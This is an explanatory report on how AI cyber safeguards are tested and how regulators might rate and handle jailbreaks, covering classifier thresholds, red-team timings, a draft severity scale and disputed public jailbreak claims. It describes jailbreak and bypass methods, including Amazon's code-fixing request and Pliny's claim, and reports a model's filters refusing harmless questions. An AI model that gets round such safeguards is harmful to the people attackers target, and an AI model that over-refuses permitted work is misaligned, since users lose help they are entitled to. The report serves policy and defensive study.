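Fable 5's cyber safeguards work in two stages. A detector examines the model's internal activity in every conversation and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model, which helps decide whether to block. Anthropic creates its safety margin by setting a low threshold for what counts as suspicious.

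Because harmful requests are rare, each additional one that the system catches can cost thousands of harmless ones. Take a million requests, 100 of them harmful, with invented error rates:

| Setting | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Catches 95% of harmful requests, blocks 0.5% of harmless ones | 5 | About 5,000 |
| Catches 99% of harmful requests, blocks 5% of harmless ones | 1 | About 50,000 |

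The stricter setting blocks four more harmful requests and about 45,000 more harmless ones. That could be a good trade if each harmful request might shut down a hospital, but a terrible one if the worst outcome is a defaced website.

Fable 5's wide safety margin caused it to refuse many harmless questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model answered 93.18% of questions correctly on a graduate-level science test, but only 55.56% when refusals counted as failures, which moved it from second place to 94th. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* describes its filters as almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model, and gives the question "What is protein?" as an example. Anthropic has since reduced the number of false alarms, but it also gave Fable 5.1 a wide margin because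 of that model's greater hacking ability.

A developer could block every attack by refusing every request, so a block rate for attacks means little without the share of harmless requests the same system blocks at the same setting.

### Refusals in ordinary tests

Developers also publish how often a model declines plainly harmful requests. Anthropic tests this in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Without any special instructions, Fable 5 responded harmlessly to 96.94% of such requests and Mythos 5 to 97.09%. Mythos 5 scored about the same without Fable 5's extra safeguards, so this test evidently measures very little of their effect. Those safeguards don't cover many of the policy areas tested, such as self-harm and elections.

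The test is also a poor guide to how well safety tuning withstands an attacker. Opus 4.8 scored 97.46%, slightly better than Fable 5, yet the automated attacker got it to complete 57% of the offensive cyber tasks. An ordinary test consists of harmful requests, each made once in plain words. Safety tuning teaches a model to recognise requests like those in its training, and an attacker looks for requests that differ from them. A high score shows that the model will probably refuse careless or impulsive users, which has some value, but it doesn't show that the model will withstand a determined attacker.

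The matching test for harmless requests can also mislead. Fable 5 refused only 0.01% of them, which seems inconsistent with the complaints about its filters. But when a classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 usually answers instead, and Anthropic presumably doesn't count that as a refusal.

### From test results to a safety case

UK AISI has tried to bring some order to this evidence. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that a developer take five steps:

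1. State what the safeguards must prevent, and which attackers they must withstand.
2. List the safeguards, including those that limit access and those that keep the others effective over time.
3. Collect evidence that they are good enough, and have third parties gather or assess some of it.
4. Plan regular retests, because new jailbreaks appear.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, write down why, and show this reasoning to outsiders.

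Anthropic did state a requirement of sorts for Fable 5, saying it expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. UK AISI's result is roughly consistent with this for long tasks but inconsistent with it for single questions. The requirement also came without an explanation of why several days would be enough, which is the kind of reasoning needed for the fifth step.

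A safety case, a document that ARI wants developers to submit before release, supplies that reasoning. It has four parts. The claim is what the developer wants others to accept, the evidence is test results and other facts, and the argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. The rebuttals are reasons the argument might fail, and each needs an answer.

The example by Clymer and colleagues, some of whom work at UK AISI, shows how this might look for misuse. Their imaginary developer has a model that could help a novice with less than $30,000 cause large-scale harm. The developer claims that its safeguards keep the expected harm below a set limit. To support this, it has to show, among other things, that its red team is at least as capable as the attackers it worries about. As evidence, it says that it hires people with a record of breaking safeguards, pays them large sums for success,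 and gives them no shares in the company. It then argues that novices will need at least as long as these experts to get past the safeguards.

A novice could get around the safeguards by buying a jailbreak from an expert. To account for this, the paper lets the red team search black markets for jailbreaks and has the developer buy up those that a novice could afford.

The developer tests account bans separately, because constant bans would keep the main red team from working. It tells team members when they would have lost an account and adds time to their score. A second team finds out how long it takes to get a new account.

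### Turning hours into risk

The red team's result is a curve showing how many hours it takes to get a given number of harmful requests answered. To translate those hours into risk, Clymer and colleagues estimate the expected yearly harm as

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of people who try in a year, and *D* is the damage from one success. *f*(*t*) describes how long attackers are willing to work, and *p*(*t*) is an attacker's chance of success after working for time *t*. Safeguards delay attackers, so if evading them takes six months, an attacker reaches the same chance of success six months later. The model's uplift is *R* with the protected model minus *R* with no model.

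Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 novices start trying each year. An unprotected model gives those who work for three months a 10% chance of success. If 25 of them would persist that long, an average of 2.5 succeed. Safeguards that take six months to evade raise the time needed to nine months. If only five people would work that long, with the same 10% chance, an average of 0.5 succeed. If 0.3 would have succeeded without AI, the protected model adds 0.2 successes a year, and multiplying that by *D* gives the expected damage.

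The developer keeps testing after release and promises to fix the safeguards or restrict access within a month if the estimated risk is on course to exceed the limit. In a simulation to check this deadline, a universal jailbreak suddenly appeared. With the example settings, risk took three months to pass the limit, because novices still needed time to do the work.

This is the most useful part of the example for a regulator, because it connects a test result to a decision. It is also the most fragile, because experts have to guess how many people will try and how long they will persist. The paper describes its model as a toy with highly uncertain parameters. The one-month deadline is arbitrary, and the paper acknowledges that the method does not suit harms that need only a few requests or happen fast. That is a problem for Fable 5, since someone who gets a working exploit can use it the same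 day. A safety case for its cyber safeguards would need a much shorter deadline, or safeguards that rarely fail.

The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the example as one of several possible approaches. A developer might instead show that its model is too weak to be dangerous, or help harden the systems that attackers would target. Anthropic could not plausibly have argued that a Mythos-class model was too weak.

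### What government testers have found

The UK AI Security Institute says it has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, so the time needed to break a model's safeguards is more informative than a pass-or-fail result. For safeguards against biological misuse, the institute reports that this time rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart.

*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), by the head of the institute's red team, reports that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours in six months, a roughly 40-fold increase. Biological misuse took five hours to unlock, while other harmful content took ten minutes. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance. Davies attributes the gains to engineering effort, so a regulator can't assume that the next model will be safer because it is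 more capable.

In 2026 the team got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report in The Star. The testers passed their findings to OpenAI, which could then try to fix the problem.

The testers who needed seven hours are among the best red-teamers in the world, and an ordinary criminal might need weeks or never succeed. But once one person finds a jailbreak, others can copy it. Times from different years are also hard to compare, because the testers improve along with the safeguards.

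Less is public about American testing. Anthropic has summarized CAISI's verdict on Fable 5's safeguards, but the testing hours, tasks and success rates are not public.

### Who should check?

Developers will always do most of the testing, because they know the system best and can retest it after each change. But they also write the tasks, define success and choose what to publish. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results in the card. The reviewers also objected that Anthropic had placed some declines in safety beneath a reassuring headline. They found similar problems at OpenAI and Google, and credited Anthropic with disclosing more than either on some points. They reviewed the documentation but did not test the safeguards.

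Government testers have no product to sell and can get very good access. In 2025 Anthropic said that government researchers had worked with its systems at several stages of development, and with early safeguards and internal security information. But developers can withdraw this access. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that UK AISI did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before its release. The Cabinet Office says that the institute still collaborates closely with Anthropic, and neither side has disclosed whether the institute will get the model later.

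Secrecy is a further problem in the United States. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the White House, OpenAI, Anthropic and others reviewed a framework for evaluating models in August, but that the White House would not publish it. If the criteria stay secret, outsiders can't tell how demanding they are, even when they know a model passed.

Paid auditors are about to join them. On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the voluntary agreement covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of its terms as "police yourselves".

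The first deadlines were set on 3 December. By the end of the year, each company must set up an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, but it faces no penalty for missing the date, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards will follow in January. So the companies will choose their auditors before settling the standards for those controls.

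An auditor who depends on a developer for fees has a reason to be lenient. Public companies also pay the firms that audit their accounts, but the law requires those audits, and in the United States an independent board inspects the auditors. The Accord would be much more valuable with a similar legal requirement and independent inspections.

Even without it, an auditor with full access could settle some questions that outsiders can't, such as whether red-teamers attacked the same system that customers use. Most of the published hours of testing on Fable 5's safeguards were spent on a different system. Auditors are less suited to deciding which harms to test for and what result counts as a failure. Government testers should decide both before testing starts, because neither the developer nor a firm it pays has much reason to make the test hard.

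## How serious is a given jailbreak?

People will keep getting past safeguards, however good the testing becomes. Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, proved in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*. Regulators therefore need a way to rank jailbreaks by severity, because the word "jailbreak" covers very different events.

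Some jailbreaks are harmless. The Resilient Cyber essay describes a search for research papers on jailbreaks, during which Fable 5's classifier blocked the question and passed it to Opus 4.8. Rewording the question until Fable 5 answered would have counted as a jailbreak, but it would only have produced a reading list. People also call it a jailbreak when a trick makes a model reveal its system prompt (the standing instructions its developer gives it), even though Anthropic publishes Claude's. The most serious kind is a prompt that anyone could paste in to get a model to write ransomware, break into networks and sabotage power stations.

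Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four groups, which helps to place a bypass between these extremes.

| Group | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water supplies | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't find | Block until Anthropic can limit such work to people it trusts |
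| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow much of it, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, fixing known flaws | Allow |

One jailbreak report can fall into several groups. Amazon's researchers asked Fable 5 to fix code, which is benign if the flaws are already known. The model had to find flaws to do this, which is low-risk if other models can find them too. In one case it also demonstrated an exploit, and writing exploits is classed as high-risk. The groups describe the kind of work a jailbreak unlocks, but not how much it helps an attacker.

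### The four axes

In early July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of the scale it is developing with Amazon and other companies, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). An assessor scores each jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain, or uplift, is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of a human expert, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. Unreliable output lowers the score. If a model reports twenty flaws and only an expert can tell which three are real, the attacker still has to supply the expertise.
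- Breadth is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack on which the same technique works. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort it takes to get from knowing the technique to a working attack. A prompt that works on the first or second try scores high, and one that needs skilled prompting and many retries scores low.
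- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. It gets full marks if it is public, or so obvious that it might as well be. It scores 0 if finding it takes months of specialist work, or if a trusted researcher reported it and is keeping it secret.

Capability gain depends on how much a jailbreak's output helps someone who knows hacking, while ease of weaponization depends on how much skill with language models it takes to get that output. The output could be new even to an expert hacker and still take weeks of careful prompting to get.

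### From scores to a level

The assessor adds the four scores to get a level: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If "several" meant four, one CJS-4 jailbreak would be as serious as 64 at CJS-1, so an official can learn very little from a count of jailbreaks that ignores their levels.

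*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes Anthropic's examples from both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4. A harmless example of SQL injection, a standard attack that slips database commands into a web form, is CJS-0 because it comes from common tutorials.

Two rules limit the assessor. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy and well known it is. And the calculated level is a floor, so the assessor may raise it but not lower it. Anthropic gives three possible reasons for raising it:

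- One output is dangerous enough by itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software.
- The developer has no way to fix the problem soon.
- The jailbreak is materially worse in combination with other unfixed findings.

The zero rule is sensible, but it means a small difference in capability gain can change the score sharply. A technique that is public, effortless and works on everything is rated CJS-0 if it gives no capability gain, but with even a slight gain it also gets full marks on the other three axes. Distinguishing no gain from a slight one may be the hardest judgement on the scale.

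The floor stops a developer from lowering a level after calculating it, but not from scoring the axes leniently. It is also unclear whether an assessor may raise a level after a zero has ended the scoring.

### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic's Log4Shell example describes three hypothetical jailbreaks that get a model to find the flaw, two set in December 2021 and one set today. The capability gain is large in the first two. A technique that found only this flaw would score 0 for breadth, but the assessor could still raise the level because the first reason for doing so covers finds like Log4Shell. IBM's *What is Log4Shell?* reports that an estimated 10% of all digital assets were vulnerable.

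In the third the gain is zero, so the level is CJS-0.

Log4Shell itself still scores 10 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard scale for software flaws, and a company that never updated its logging software is as exposed as it was in 2021. The two ratings are compatible because CVSS rates the flaw, while CJS rates what an attacker gains by jailbreaking a model to find it.

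A CJS level therefore needs a date and a list of the tools used for comparison. An official who finds a jailbreak rated CJS-3 in a file from last spring can't assume it would get the same level now. The new level can be lower despite the floor, because the floor applies only to a single assessment and a new baseline requires a new assessment.

### Scoring the Amazon report

The scale was still unpublished when the government acted in June, but it shows where the two sides disagreed. The table gives the lowest and highest scores that seem defensible for the jailbreak in Amazon's report.

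| Axis | Low reading | High reading |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero, because weaker models can do the same | High, because the technique gives access to a Mythos-class model |
| Breadth | Modest, because it unlocks one kind of work | High, because people can ask for fixes to any program |
| Ease of weaponization | Modest, because the researchers needed several manual steps to produce test scripts | High, because the prompt is a plain request |
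| Discoverability | Low, while Amazon kept its report private | Full marks, because any programmer might ask a model to fix code |

Capability gain determines the rating. If Anthropic's comparison tests are right, the gain is zero and the jailbreak is CJS-0, even on the high reading of the other three axes. The administration's concern was also about capability gain. Sources told Axios that Amazon's report showed how to reach parts of Mythos that pose a national security threat. If they were right, the gain was large, and a simple, obvious and widely applicable prompt would put the jailbreak near the top of the scale.

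Anthropic's draft gives some support to both sides. It stresses the quality of the output, which favours the company's focus on what the researchers obtained. But it defines severity by the capabilities a jailbreak unblocks, which may go well beyond what one group of researchers tried. Anthropic also writes that it would not want attackers to have a jailbreak that lets Fable reliably find types of flaws no other model can. CJS-0 is the right level for the results in the report, but the level for the technique will remain unknown until someone publishes a test of it on difficult, unfamiliar code.

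Within days, Anthropic described the technique in its public statement on the directive. Anybody could then try it, so Amazon's discretion no longer justified a low score for discoverability. Publishing the description was reasonable if the gain really was zero, but a serious mistake if the administration was right.

Willison quotes Moussouris's argument that any fix would weaken the model for defenders, by which she meant that the behaviour was legitimate. But Anthropic treats the lack of a quick fix as one reason to raise a jailbreak's severity level, so an official who thought the jailbreak provided any gain could cite her argument in support of a higher level.

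Until someone has run a comparison, officials should treat the gain as unknown, not zero, and get the test done quickly. A quick test is feasible. By the time Anthropic issued its statement, three days after the launch, it had already compared the results in the report with what OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and other models could do.

### When rivals catch up

The baseline has changed a lot since June. Zhipu AI, a Chinese company known abroad as Z.ai, has released GLM-5.3 as an open-weight model, so anyone can download, run and alter it. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards.

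GLM-5.3 is also strong at exploiting software. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that it built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on the ExploitBench browser exercises. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from the public in April, managed 56, but the difference is small enough that it could be due to chance. On a second test, which required taking full control of open-source programs, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% of tasks and Mythos Preview on 6%. GLM-5.3's predecessor and Opus 4.6 had both scored zero.

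Fasano and colleagues published this analysis for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu and has an interest in making open models look dangerous. But others also rated GLM-5.3's cyber capabilities highly. In September, the US testing centre CAISI ranked it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The security firm Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. That was the best result the firm had recorded for an open model, though still behind the leading closed ones (AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026)).

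Suppose somebody jailbreaks a closed model and gets it to build exploits about as well as Mythos Preview did. In June hardly any public tool could match that, so the jailbreak would have given an attacker a large gain. By October an assessor could point to GLM-5.3 and score the gain at or near zero. The lower score is correct, because an attacker who can download GLM-5.3 doesn't need the jailbreak. Yet attackers as a group can do more than they could in June, and a regulator who tracked only jailbreak scores would think things had improved.

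The problem also arises without open models. If five companies sell models that can all write the same dangerous exploit once jailbroken, each company can truthfully say that jailbreaking its model adds nothing, because attackers could use any of the other four. Fixing one model would achieve little, but fixing all five might prevent a great deal of harm. Weak safeguards at one company therefore lower the scores of jailbreaks at all the others, and only the first company to pass the baseline faces a high score.

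Anthropic counts "other, weaker AI models" among the existing tools, but it is unclear whether that includes jailbroken models or only models as they normally behave. If jailbroken rivals count, a single prompt that worked on every frontier model would provide no uplift on any of them. Anthropic can't intend that, and a sentence in the next version could rule it out.

0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a scale that works the opposite way. 0DIN, which pays researchers for jailbreaks, scores each technique from 0 to 10, with higher scores for techniques that work on more companies' models. This scale is better for measuring a weakness that the whole industry shares, but worse for judging whether restricting one company's model would help, which is the question the US government faced in June.

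To track the total danger, a regulator needs a different kind of estimate. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) sets out nine models of cyberattacks. Each divides an attack into steps and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much harm they do. Suppose, hypothetically, that 1,000 attackers each make one attempt a year and 2% succeed, which gives 20 successful attacks. If better tools raise the number of attackers to 3,000 and the success rate to 3%, there are 90 successful attacks, even though every jailbreak may have scored CJS-1 or lower. Such estimates are rough because nobody knows how many people will try, but they can reflect a rise in danger across the whole industry.

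Public records of attacks contain little sign of this so far. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports AI researcher Nathan Lambert's view that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after its release. This is weak reassurance, because a month is short and people who run a downloaded model on their own computers leave no records with its developer. But it counts against treating strong test results as proof that disaster is imminent.

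### What happened with CVSS

Anthropic mentions CVSS in a footnote as an example of the kind of agreed standard that jailbreaks lack. Security teams have used CVSS for nearly two decades, so its history is a useful guide to what may go wrong with one for jailbreaks.

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* uses base metrics for the features of a flaw that stay constant over time and across users, threat metrics for those that change over time, and environmental metrics for those particular to one user's systems. If nobody supplies the threat and environmental information, the calculation uses worst-case values.

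CJS combines lasting and changing features in one number. The capabilities a technique unlocks in a model are fairly stable, at least until the developer changes the safeguards, but the capabilities of other tools change every few months. Reporting the two separately would solve much of the moving-baseline problem. Officials could see, for example, that a jailbreak still produced working browser exploits and that three other products now did too.

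Critics of CVSS mostly object to how people have used it. A Resilient Cyber essay complains that CVSS measures theoretical severity "in a vacuum", without considering whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or the affected system is reachable from the internet. The essay cites research which found that choosing what to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. For years, US federal agencies set repair deadlines largely by CVSS score. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, has since ended this practice with its directive BOD 26-04. Agencies now decide by answering questions about exploitation, exposure and similar facts.

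Security teams can also use the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the probability that someone will exploit a given flaw within 30 days. According to Resilient Cyber, it can reduce risk as much as a CVSS-based strategy with an eighth of the repair work. No comparable forecast exists for jailbreaks, and building one would require records of which jailbreaks criminals use, and developers hold most of those records.

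A law that restricted every model with a CJS-3 jailbreak would repeat the mistake that CISA has just corrected, because none of the four axes measures whether anyone is using the jailbreak. Anthropic does consider actual use in its response plan. Its example of the most severe class is a jailbreak that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banks, and it promises to start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms such a case.

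The scale also omits what the jailbroken model is connected to. Resilient Cyber points out that the same technique is far more serious against a model that can change a company's production systems by itself than against a customer-service chatbot. A developer can't score this for every customer, and Resilient Cyber expects that most customers won't score it either, judging by their record with CVSS.

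### Who keeps the score?

Companies that sell frontier models are writing the scale that others will use to judge their products. They know the most about jailbreaks, so a good scale would be hard to write without them. But they also benefit from its central design choice, which is to measure what a jailbreak adds beyond what rival products offer, and each company will normally be the first to score its own failures. Resilient Cyber compares this to software vendors rating the vulnerabilities in their own products, as some do, and wants an industry body to take over.

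The essay favours a move to OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security that is developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System. The system, now at version 0.8, covers AI flaws in general, including poisoned training data and misaligned agents. The essay's writer is a founding member of the project and admits to being biased. Other founding members come from NIST and the National Security Agency, but also from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, so the move would reduce the developers' influence but not end it.

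Having several parties score each jailbreak independently might achieve more than moving the scoring system to a new organization. The researcher who reports a jailbreak, the developer and a government tester could each score it before seeing the others' results, then publish their scores on all four axes with the list of comparison tools. If they had done this in June, the disagreement over capability gain would have been obvious within a day.

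CJS is also limited to cybersecurity, so a jailbreak that helped someone run an ordinary fraud or grow a dangerous virus would have no CJS level. 0DIN's tests include a biological example, anthrax, but they score the content of an answer instead of comparing it with what people can already find out. Applying the CJS axes to biology would also be risky. Software companies can fix a flaw after a jailbreak exposes it, but nobody can fix the human body's vulnerabilities in the same way, so a narrow and awkward jailbreak that revealed one new method could be as bad as a universal one.

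*Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the drafters had also set out to find a standard definition of "universal jailbreak". The published draft instead treats universality as a matter of degree, on the breadth axis, which is probably wiser given how much definitions vary. The scale has changed little in public since July. Anthropic invited criticism and opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. But in late November its page still described the scale as an early draft, and none of the posts listed on Anthropic's *Security* page from 30 July to 2 December announces a revision. There is no public sign that a government or another developer has started using the scale to make decisions.

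## How should regulators treat jailbreaks announced in public?

Within days of Fable 5's launch, Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous hacker well known for jailbreaks, claimed on X to have "liberated" the model. Pliny posted several screenshots and said they had obtained useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Pliny also released what was supposedly Fable 5's system prompt.

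Anthropic replied that the posts did not demonstrate a jailbreak of its safety systems. Pliny had got past the model's own refusals, which people can do with nearly every language model, but not past the classifiers, which run separately. The company said some of the outputs did not come from Fable 5, and the rest contained only general information that was already public. It had also reviewed recent usage and found no sign that anyone had used a bypass to get dangerous content.

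### What an official could learn from the posts

If the screenshots are genuine, Pliny defeated at least some of Fable 5's safety tuning, and Anthropic did not really deny it. The dispute was mostly about whether this counts as a jailbreak. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak has to bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. But the draft severity scale Anthropic published in July uses a broader definition, which covers bypassing any of its safeguards, including safety training. By that definition Pliny did have a jailbreak, though one at the bottom of the scale if Anthropic is right about the outputs.

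Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* notes that the argument over what counts as a jailbreak recurs with every major release, because researchers tend to count any restricted output and developers count only a complete, reliable bypass. Regulators can avoid this argument by asking which safeguard failed and what the model produced.

The screenshots could not show which model wrote the answers. Requests blocked by the classifiers go to Opus 4.8, a weaker model, so a conversation that began with Fable 5 may end with answers from Opus 4.8. Anthropic may have been referring to these answers when it mentioned outputs that did not come from Fable 5. If so, the screenshots of those outputs are evidence that the classifiers worked.

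It was also unclear how much Pliny's technique contributed. People rarely post their failed attempts, and models sometimes give harmful answers without any trick. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models on the same harmful requests with and without known jailbreak techniques. The models gave unsafe answers to about 11% of the plain requests and 19% of those with a jailbreak. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers with a jailbreak than without one. So an official who sees one alarming answer needs to know whether the plain request would have produced it too.

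A jailbroken model's alarming answer may be wrong. If a recipe for an explosive omits a crucial step, only a chemist can tell that it won't work. AI judges are a poor substitute because, as Maple and colleagues found, they tend to label safe answers as unsafe.

Anthropic's reply was also hard to check, because the company told reporters its conclusions but kept the full technical record private. Its review of usage may also be weaker than it sounds, because a search of the logs finds only the bypasses that the company's monitoring can recognise. But Anthropic could look up the actual conversations, which no outsider could do. An authority with the power to demand those logs could probably have found out within a day which model had answered and whether a classifier had fired.

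### Fame is a poor guide to danger

Pliny's claim spread faster than anyone checked it. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) stated as fact that someone had bypassed the restriction on cyberattacks. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, went further and blamed the government's order on Pliny's post, although officials and most press accounts pointed to Amazon's private report. Neither statement adds evidence about what Pliny obtained, though someone who read both might think that two experts had confirmed the jailbreak.

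Hall works for the bug-bounty company 0DIN, which ran its catalogue of known jailbreaks against Fable 5 before the suspension. Eleven worked, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. Hall calls eleven a minimum because the suspension cut the testing short. He does not say how many jailbreaks the catalogue holds or what the eleven unlocked. 0DIN also sells a scanner that runs this kind of test. Even so, at least eleven other jailbreaks went almost unnoticed while the public argued about one bypass, and any of them could have been more serious.

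Suppose that 5 of 100 public jailbreak claims are serious, and that officials look only at the 10 most widely shared. If how widely a claim is shared is unrelated to how serious it is, officials have a 58% chance of missing all 5 serious claims.

### What publication changes

A public jailbreak has a large advantage as evidence because others can try it. A government tester can run a published prompt the same day without asking the developer or the discoverer for anything. Other developers can check whether their own models have the same weakness.

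Attackers can use a published jailbreak too, so it gets the highest score for discoverability on Anthropic's draft scale. Nobody can take back a post once people have copied it, so Maple and colleagues treated every decision to publish their own results as irreversible and judged it by the worst realistic harm, not the typical one. A developer can block a published technique on its own servers, but it cannot fix copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

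Jailbreak techniques that seem harmless when published can become dangerous later. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, describe research by one of them that combined simple public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models. This is a reason for caution about publishing, but it also suggests that keeping one more technique secret may achieve little when attackers already have others to combine.

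Criminals do use jailbreaks. Mascellino (2026), in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*, reports that a Russian-speaking hacker called Trim built a commercial attack tool on jailbroken Claude models. But Trim may have found the jailbreaks himself or bought them, so his case is not evidence that criminals rely on public posts.

Officials need to assess a publicly announced jailbreak quickly. If the technique works and its output is dangerous, attackers have had access to it since it was published, so a careful assessment that takes two months is nearly useless.

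### Sorting a hundred claims

Fast checks make mistakes, and when serious claims are rare, most of the claims they flag are false alarms. Take the same 100 claims, of which 5 are serious, and suppose a quick check catches 90% of the serious ones and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. These rates are invented, but the pattern holds for any good but imperfect check. The table shows fractions of a claim because its figures are averages.

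| | All claims | Flagged by the first check | Flagged by both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | 5 | 4.5 | 4.05 |
| Not serious | 95 | 9.5 | 0.95 |
| Total | 100 | 14 | 5 |
| Share that is serious | 5% | 32% | 81% |

The first check flags 90% of serious claims and 10% of harmless ones. Because harmless claims outnumber serious ones by 19 to 1, it flags about 14 of every 100 claims, and only about a third of those are serious. A flag multiplies the odds that a claim is serious by nine, from 1:19 to 9:19. If a second independent check with the same error rates also flags the claim, the odds rise to 81:19.

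A one-in-three chance easily justifies a day of a tester's time or a request for the developer's logs. It would be a weak basis for taking a model away from its users, since it falls short even of "more likely than not". After two checks the odds are much better, but the checks have also dismissed about one of the five serious claims. Where the worst case is very bad, officials should recheck claims on which the checkers disagree.

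The second check adds this much only if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. Suppose the second checker reads the same screenshots and wrongly agrees with half of the first checker's false alarms. Then only 46% of the claims both flag are serious. Two AI judges that tend to raise the same false alarms would have the same problem. In a better second check, a different person runs the technique again and a different expert grades the answers. The opinions Moussouris and Stamos gave on Amazon's findings in June were less independent than that, since both had information from people involved in the dispute.

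Officials can also raise the share of alarms that are real before any checking starts, by asking for a proper record with each claim. If this weeded out 60 of the harmless claims and none of the serious ones, 56% of the first check's alarms would be real.

### A minimum record

A usable report needs six things:

- **The model version.** This includes how the person reached the model, since an app, a direct connection for programmers and another company's product may have different safeguards. The time and a session identifier let the developer find the conversation in its logs.
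- **The full transcript, held privately.** It should include the failed attempts and whatever came before the striking answer. A testing body can hold it, so that reviewers see everything and attackers see nothing.
- **The success rate.** "It worked 3 times in 200" and "it worked 190 times in 200" describe very different jailbreaks. The reporter should also record how often the plain request works.
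- **Expert grading.** Somebody with knowledge of the field, and preferably no tie to either side, judges whether the answer is correct and would help an attacker.
- **A comparison with other models.** The same task goes to several models that anyone can use, and to a search engine.
- **The reporter's interests.** These include employers, investments, bounties and products for sale. They can point both ways, as with Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and also sells models of its own.

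Existing forms for reporting AI flaws often omit information that developers need. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 reporting systems and found that they had between 7 and 53 questions. Developers said they need to know the model's version and how the reporter accessed it, but most forms have a field only for the model's name. Developers and coordinating bodies also wanted to know whether the reporter had already gone public, since that makes a fix more urgent, but only two of the forms include that question.

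FLARE-AI is a free tool that produces one standard report and can send it to many developers and agencies at once. It has only six required questions, so that people finish it, and success rates and session identifiers are optional. The required part doesn't include expert grading or a comparison with other models, which is reasonable for a tool that mainly helps developers fix things. A regulator deciding whether to restrict a model needs both, but should not expect every volunteer to supply them. If an anonymous post contains a working prompt for making nerve gas, officials should test it at once and fill in the record themselves.

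Researchers worry that they will lose credit for a discovery if they report it privately. They could publish a cryptographic hash of the transcript, as Anthropic did for flaws that Mythos Preview had found, and use it later to prove that they had it first.

### Private reports, bounties and publication

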